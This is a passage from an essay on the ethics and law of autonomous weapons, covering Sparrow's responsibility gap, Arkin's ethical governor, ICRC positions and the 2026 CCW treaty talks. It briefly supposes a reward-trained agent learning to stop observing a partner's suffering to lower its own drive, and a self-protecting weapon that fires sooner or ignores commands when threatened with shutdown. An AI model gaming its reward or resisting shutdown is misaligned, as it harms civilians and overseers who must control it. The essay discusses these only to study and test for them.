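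Heller also complains that his view is falsifiable and his opponents' is not. That is a fair criticism of anyone who predicts that machines will always fight less lawfully than soldiers, but not of the dignity objection, which is a claim about what people owe each other. Casualty figures could not disprove that claim, just as they could not prove Heller's own assumption that outcomes are what matter. His comparison with real soldiers is therefore strongest against the objections about judgement and mercy. It does not refute the dignity objection, though it does show that acting on that objection might lead to more casualties.

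### Concern without feeling

Another complaint in Heller's survey of the critics is that killing requires someone who can suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice, which a machine can't do. Man and Damasio's vulnerable machine partly answers this, because it would have something to lose. But having a stake in its own survival does not mean that it recognises anyone else's, so a drone that protects its own battery shows the man with the letter no more respect when it kills him than a drone that doesn't.

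Coupling, in which one agent's drive rises with another's, comes closer to what the critics find missing. It gives the agent functional concern, meaning that another's condition changes its behaviour as caring would. Nothing in Yoshida and Man's simulations suggests that their agents feel anything. Whether functional concern would be enough depends on the objection.

Functional concern might be enough for mercy, as far as results go. The coupled agent gives food to a hungry partner, and a wounded man can be helped whether or not his helper feels pity. An army would still have to extend that concern to enemy soldiers, and it has reasons not to. Functional concern is not enough for judgement, because it supplies a motive but not the ability to see what a situation requires, so a drone strongly coupled to civilians could still misread a funeral.

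The right-reasons objection is harder to assess, because a coupled agent acts to lower its own drive, and other people's needs are only one part of that drive. One test would be to let the agent stop observing its partner. In the version that estimates the partner's energy from an expression, switching the estimate from hungry to contented would lower the agent's drive and so earn it a reward. An agent trained only to collect such rewards would learn to look away if that option was easy to find. People look away from suffering too, but they can also regard doing so as a failure. A designer could block the option, and the agent would then help reliably, but it would be odd to say that it helped for the partner's sake.

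Felt experience seems to matter most in objections about dignity. Human Rights Watch objects that these weapons would not be "sentient beings capable of feeling compassion", so representing another's hunger as a number would not meet its objection. Purves and colleagues leave open whether moral judgement needs consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together, but they doubt that a robot could have any of these.

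Feeling cannot be sufficient for moral judgement, because human sociopaths are conscious and feel pain. It may not be necessary at the moment of acting either. A medic who has treated a hundred casualties that day may feel nothing for the next one and still treat him with complete respect. A critic could answer that the medic knows from her own life what pain and loss are, and that this guides her care even when she is numb. This seems the most plausible version of the demand for felt experience, since it requires understanding gained from having lived, rather than an emotion each time someone fires.

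No existing design comes close to supplying moral judgement, and it is unclear what test could show that one did. A variable called "health" or "guilt" shows only that a program's behaviour depends on a number. If engineers did build a weapon that understood death because it could suffer, they would answer one moral objection but raise another, because they would be sending something that can suffer to war.

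### Pope Leo XIV on delegating lethal force

Pope Leo XIV would not let a machine decide to kill. His first encyclical (an authoritative papal letter), *Magnifica Humanitas*, released on 25 May 2026, deals with protecting the human person in the age of AI. In a passage quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), he writes that nobody may hand over the choice to kill to "opaque or automated processes" and that it must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".

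The Pope's wording excludes both main ways of building moral restraint into an autonomous weapon. A trained network like Howard's would be opaque. Anyone can read the rules in Arkin's governor, but the governor is still automated, so making the software easier to explain would not satisfy the Pope.

Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* also includes a warning against leaving decisions on jobs, credit and public services entirely to systems that do not know "compassion, mercy, forgiveness". This is close to the objection about mercy, and if it is a reason for a person to decide who gets a loan, it is a stronger reason for a person to decide who dies. The appeal to human dignity does not depend on the Pope's authority, which non-Catholics have no reason to accept.

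The demand for "self-aware" control also applies to weapons that keep a person involved. Schwarz and Renic cite reporting that operators of the Maven system could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. At that rate, an operator has little time to think about what each approval means. A commander who launches a torpedo at a warship he has been watching might meet the Pope's standard better, even though nobody approves the final strike.

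## Who answers for the attack, and what the law asks of people

Pope Leo's demand for "responsible" control assumes that some person can answer for each use of force. Almost two decades earlier, Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can fairly answer for what a truly autonomous weapon does. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes a wrong for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

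### A war crime without a culprit

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing malfunctioned and the orders were clear. The machine understood the situation and had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it here. His argument goes like this:

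1. An army may fight only in ways that leave someone who can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. It would also be unfair to hold the commander who sent it responsible.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility either.
5. So it is unethical to use autonomous weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first step partly on grounds of respect. He argues that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. There is also a practical reason, since courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame, and he thinks anti-personnel mines share this fault.

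The second and third steps assume that the more an agent's acts come from its own reasoning and ends, the less anyone else is responsible for them. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could make unexpected choices, and the commander did not choose to bomb the prisoners. Sparrow thinks a machine could be punished only if it could suffer. The vulnerable machine that Man and Damasio propose would have something to lose, but by that standard, switching it off would not be punishment unless it felt the loss.

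The argument applies only to weapons with a very strong kind of autonomy. Sparrow says that "fire and forget" weapons raise no new ethical questions, and he leaves open how autonomous any real machine is. A drone that compares camera images with a stored target profile has no ends of its own. If engineers program it to fly to a petrol station and hit the propane tanks, it is easy to say who is to blame. A gap in responsibility is more likely when a weapon makes a mistake that nobody intended or could reasonably have foreseen.

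Sparrow accepts that an army could avoid the problem for some time by having a person approve every attack. He expects this safeguard to erode, because battles are getting faster and the military reasons for using robots are also reasons to let them fire on their own.

### The responsibility advisor

Arkin and colleagues agree that someone must answer for a robot's attacks, but they think designers can arrange this in advance, first by making the robot easier to predict. Andreas Matthias, the philosopher they cite on the responsibility gap, was concerned about machines that learn, because operators can no longer foresee what such machines will do. Arkin's robot therefore learns nothing during a mission, and any changes the ethical adaptor makes to its rules take effect only after the operator has seen an explanation of them.

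The second part of the answer is the responsibility advisor, a program that takes the operator through four stages before a mission:

1. The operator confirms that he has trained on the system and understands its prohibitions. The program gives the date of his training and lists any prohibitions that have changed since.
2. It displays every obligation to use lethal force, with an explanation in plain language. The operator must accept them one by one by ticking a box.
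3. It shows similar past missions, along with ethicists' verdicts on them, and the operator acknowledges that he has read these.
4. He gives the final authorisation.

For the convoy mission described earlier, the operator would have to read and accept the rule "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The explanations must cover why the attacks are necessary, how the robot determines that a target is a combatant, and how it keeps its response proportionate.

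Arkin and colleagues assign responsibility to the operator, the officers who write the rules of engagement, and the people who translate those rules into code. Only military personnel may run the system, because civilians have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations.

Only a human may set aside one of the robot's prohibitions, and must first receive a warning and explicitly accept responsibility. The team takes this exception from Michael Walzer, who thought that leaders might override the laws of war when facing an "imminent catastrophe" and must then bear the guilt. The override at least makes clear who broke the rule, but it also weakens the assurance that the robot will obey the law, because a commander who is losing a battle may be too quick to see a catastrophe.

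The design also has the operator check permissions more closely than prohibitions. He ticks each reason to attack, but relies on his training for the list of things the robot must not attack. The checklist would not alert him to a missing prohibition, which is more dangerous than a missing permission.

### What a signature can cover

An operator who signed the checklist and accepted the convoy rule can't claim afterwards that he didn't know the robot would attack convoys. But if the recognition software mistakes a wedding procession for a convoy, he did not agree to that and had no way to foresee it. Blaming him would punish him for someone else's mistake, and the checklist might make this more tempting because it has his name on it and not the software engineers' names.

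A person can be liable to pay for harm without being guilty of a crime. In many countries, a dog's owner must compensate the person it bites, even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. A signature could create this kind of liability, and an army could promise to explain each death to the family and compensate them. But a war crimes conviction generally requires some kind of intent or knowledge, so a signature could not make an operator guilty if they had neither.

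However, even when nobody can predict what a weapon will do in a single attack, its error rate over many attacks may be quite predictable. Suppose realistic tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 500 attacks. A commander who orders 1,000 attacks should expect about two attacks on the wrong target. He can't know which they will be, but he has knowingly accepted them, and it is fair to ask him whether the operation justified them. If nobody has measured the error rate, he is at fault for launching the weapon at all, just as a man who fires into thick fog is at fault even though he can't predict whom he will hit.

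That leaves failures that careful testing did not reveal, as sometimes happens with aircraft and medicines. If these are rare, Sparrow could treat them as the kind of accident he already accepts. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than he suggests, at least for weapons that do not learn in the field. But testing narrows it more than the checklist does. Arkin and colleagues also call for testing, and they admit it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility.

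### Duties that the law gives to people

Holding someone responsible after an attack is different from requiring someone to judge it beforehand. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I addresses some of its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues from such wording that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that commanders may use machines for technical tasks but cannot delegate the legal judgement to them.

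This is difficult when the commander doesn't know what the weapon will hit. The ICRC therefore wants him to assess, when he activates it, every strike it might make, anywhere in the area and for as long as it is active. He must also allow for changes he could reasonably foresee. If he sends a drone to find troop carriers where civilian lorries might trigger it, or without knowing what else might, he launches an indiscriminate attack. A commander who never checked would break the law even if the drone happened to hit only troop carriers.

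On this view, a commander keeps all his legal duties even if his weapon has a perfect ethical governor. The ICRC says that technical features such as self-deactivation, including any developed in future, do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. If a slower weapon would let a person intervene or warn civilians, the law may require the commander to use that one instead. Technical features still matter when he chooses between autonomous weapons, since he may have to pick the one that a person can quickly switch off. By the same reasoning, a working governor could be a reason to prefer one drone to another.

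The ICRC also wants new rules. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and limiting the rest by type of target and by the area, duration, situation and scale of use. The ICRC's longer position paper would restrict the permitted weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and allow their use only where no civilians are present.

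Those rules would forbid both simulated missions that Arkin's team used to demonstrate the governor, however well the governor worked. The first mission targeted people, and the second took place among civilians.

### Whether lawful results are enough

The opposite view is that what matters legally is whether civilians and surrendering soldiers are safe, regardless of whether a person or a program made the assessment. Heller comes close to this when he asks only that a weapon comply with the law at least as well as soldiers do in the same kind of fighting. The lawyer William Boothby reaches a related conclusion about cases where no human could have ensured compliance in advance. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes him as writing that in such cases it must be "for the autonomous system itself to make those determinations". But Boothby doubts that machines could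 lawfully make attack decisions in the foreseeable future, except in unusual places without civilians.

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, takes a position between these two. He divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what kinds of object are lawful targets, and establishing that a particular object is one of them. A commander who launches a Harpy can do the third task by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives. The Harpy does most of the rest when it detects a signal and compares it with its database. Sari concludes that nobody can meet the ICRC's requirement to complete verification at launch, because the target is still unknown at that point.

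The same problem affects proportionality. Nobody can weigh the harm from a strike against its advantage without knowing where the target is and what surrounds it. If the radar were on the roof of a school, as in Sharkey's example, no step in the Harpy's process would count the children underneath. Sari sees three ways to deal with this:

- The weapon sends its sensor data to people, who make the assessment. This slows it down.
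- Software makes the assessment. Sari reports almost universal agreement that current AI is not good enough.
- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This asks less of the software but rules out many attacks.

Arkin's table of permitted harm is an attempt at the second, and his governor would need the third to be safe in a town. Sari's account of how verification works is more realistic than the ICRC's, because a person cannot verify an object that nobody has found yet. He still holds the commander responsible for making sure that a capable person or system performs each task. In practice, both views are reasons to prefer short missions against distinctive targets, far from civilians.

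The view that results are enough is strongest when a long test record shows that a weapon complies with the law. But a commander who relies on such a record is using it to judge the attack he is about to launch, as the ICRC asks. The remaining disagreement is about weapons that might comply for reasons their users cannot explain. The ICRC would prohibit these weapons, while Heller has less reason to because he cares about compliance rates.

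### Reviewing a weapon before an army uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews. The ICRC says a reviewer must be able to understand, predict and explain how an autonomous weapon will behave, and that changes to how it selects or attacks targets require a new review.

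Much of an ethical governor would be easy to review. A lawyer could compare each rule with the treaty. Ten true-or-false conditions produce only 1,024 combinations, so a computer could check every one to confirm that the governor permits no attack when a prohibition applies. The lawyer would also notice that the top row of the table of permitted harm sets no upper limit, which conflicts with the proportionality rule.

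The recognition software would take far longer to test. If its true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 independent trials would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a reviewer would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. The trials would also have to resemble the war in which the army would use the weapon. In Shaya's radar experiment, accuracy collapsed in new scenes, which shows that a good result in one place may be weak evidence of how the software would perform in another.

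A self-protecting machine would need different tests. A reviewer could show it the same crowd twice, first with the machine undamaged and then with a simulated hit to its motor. If it labelled more people as armed the second time, self-preservation would be distorting how it identified lawful targets. The reviewer could also vary its battery level, threaten it with shutdown, and record whether it fired sooner or ignored commands.

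The machine that Man and Damasio hope for would keep learning what harms it, so it might soon differ from the machine that passed legal review. The ICRC thinks that weapons whose learning changes how they work after activation would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful under existing law. Engineers could stop the learning before the review, but the machine would then lose much of the flexibility that makes the proposal attractive.

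Draft treaty language from December 2025 would have added little to Article 36. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) says that states "should" review these weapons and significant modifications to them. It encourages states to exchange their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Other states would therefore have no right to see whether the reviewer had tested a weapon properly.

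### The treaty talks in Geneva

That text came from an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. The convention already has protocols on particular weapons, including one that banned blinding lasers before armies used them. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026 and warned that "the risks have intensified", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

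By then the expert group had a fairly detailed draft. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the draft's ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and its requirements for human judgement and control and for testing in realistic conditions. But the ICRC objected that the draft did not ban weapons that target people and no longer restricted targets to those that are military by nature. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the group adopted a heavily weakened report in September.

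The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and most participating governments argued that existing law was not designed for automated targeting decisions. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

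The title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters. Jurist describes the same states more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

Early in the week, a majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold describes how the proposal was weakened. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer said it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

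The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Thöni is right that the need for consensus left little room for more, but either Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol in 2028 just as easily. Løvold, who wants a treaty, concludes that supporters will have to pursue one elsewhere. They could agree on stricter rules there, but those rules would not bind states that refused to join.

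### US policy and the legal weight of built-in limits

US policy is still based on Directive 3000.09. Sari's paper, from the second half of 2026, cites the January 2023 version. In June the president ordered an update, which was due in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

The 2023 version of the directive requires human judgement, legal reviews and realistic testing. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. The directive does not require a weapon to have an ethical governor or to value its own survival. An ethical governor could help a weapon pass the tests, but the directive does not relax the commander's duties if a weapon has one.

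The June 2026 draft treaty text, as quoted by Sari, also calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human" and adds that "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines". Under that wording, an officer accused of an unlawful attack could not defend himself by saying that the governor had approved it.

Older treaties give legal weight to some built-in features of weapons. The ICRC notes that a 1907 convention required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions from its ban if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms. States could in principle write a similar exception for a weapon with an approved governor.

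The history of landmines suggests caution. In 1996 states tried to make mines safer with fences, monitoring and limits on how long they stayed active. The next year, a large majority decided that this was not enough for mines triggered by people and banned them. A governor, a program that judges whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm, would also be much harder to certify than a self-destruct timer. An inspector can set a timer and check whether the mine stops working on the right day, but no comparable test would show that the program's judgments were correct.
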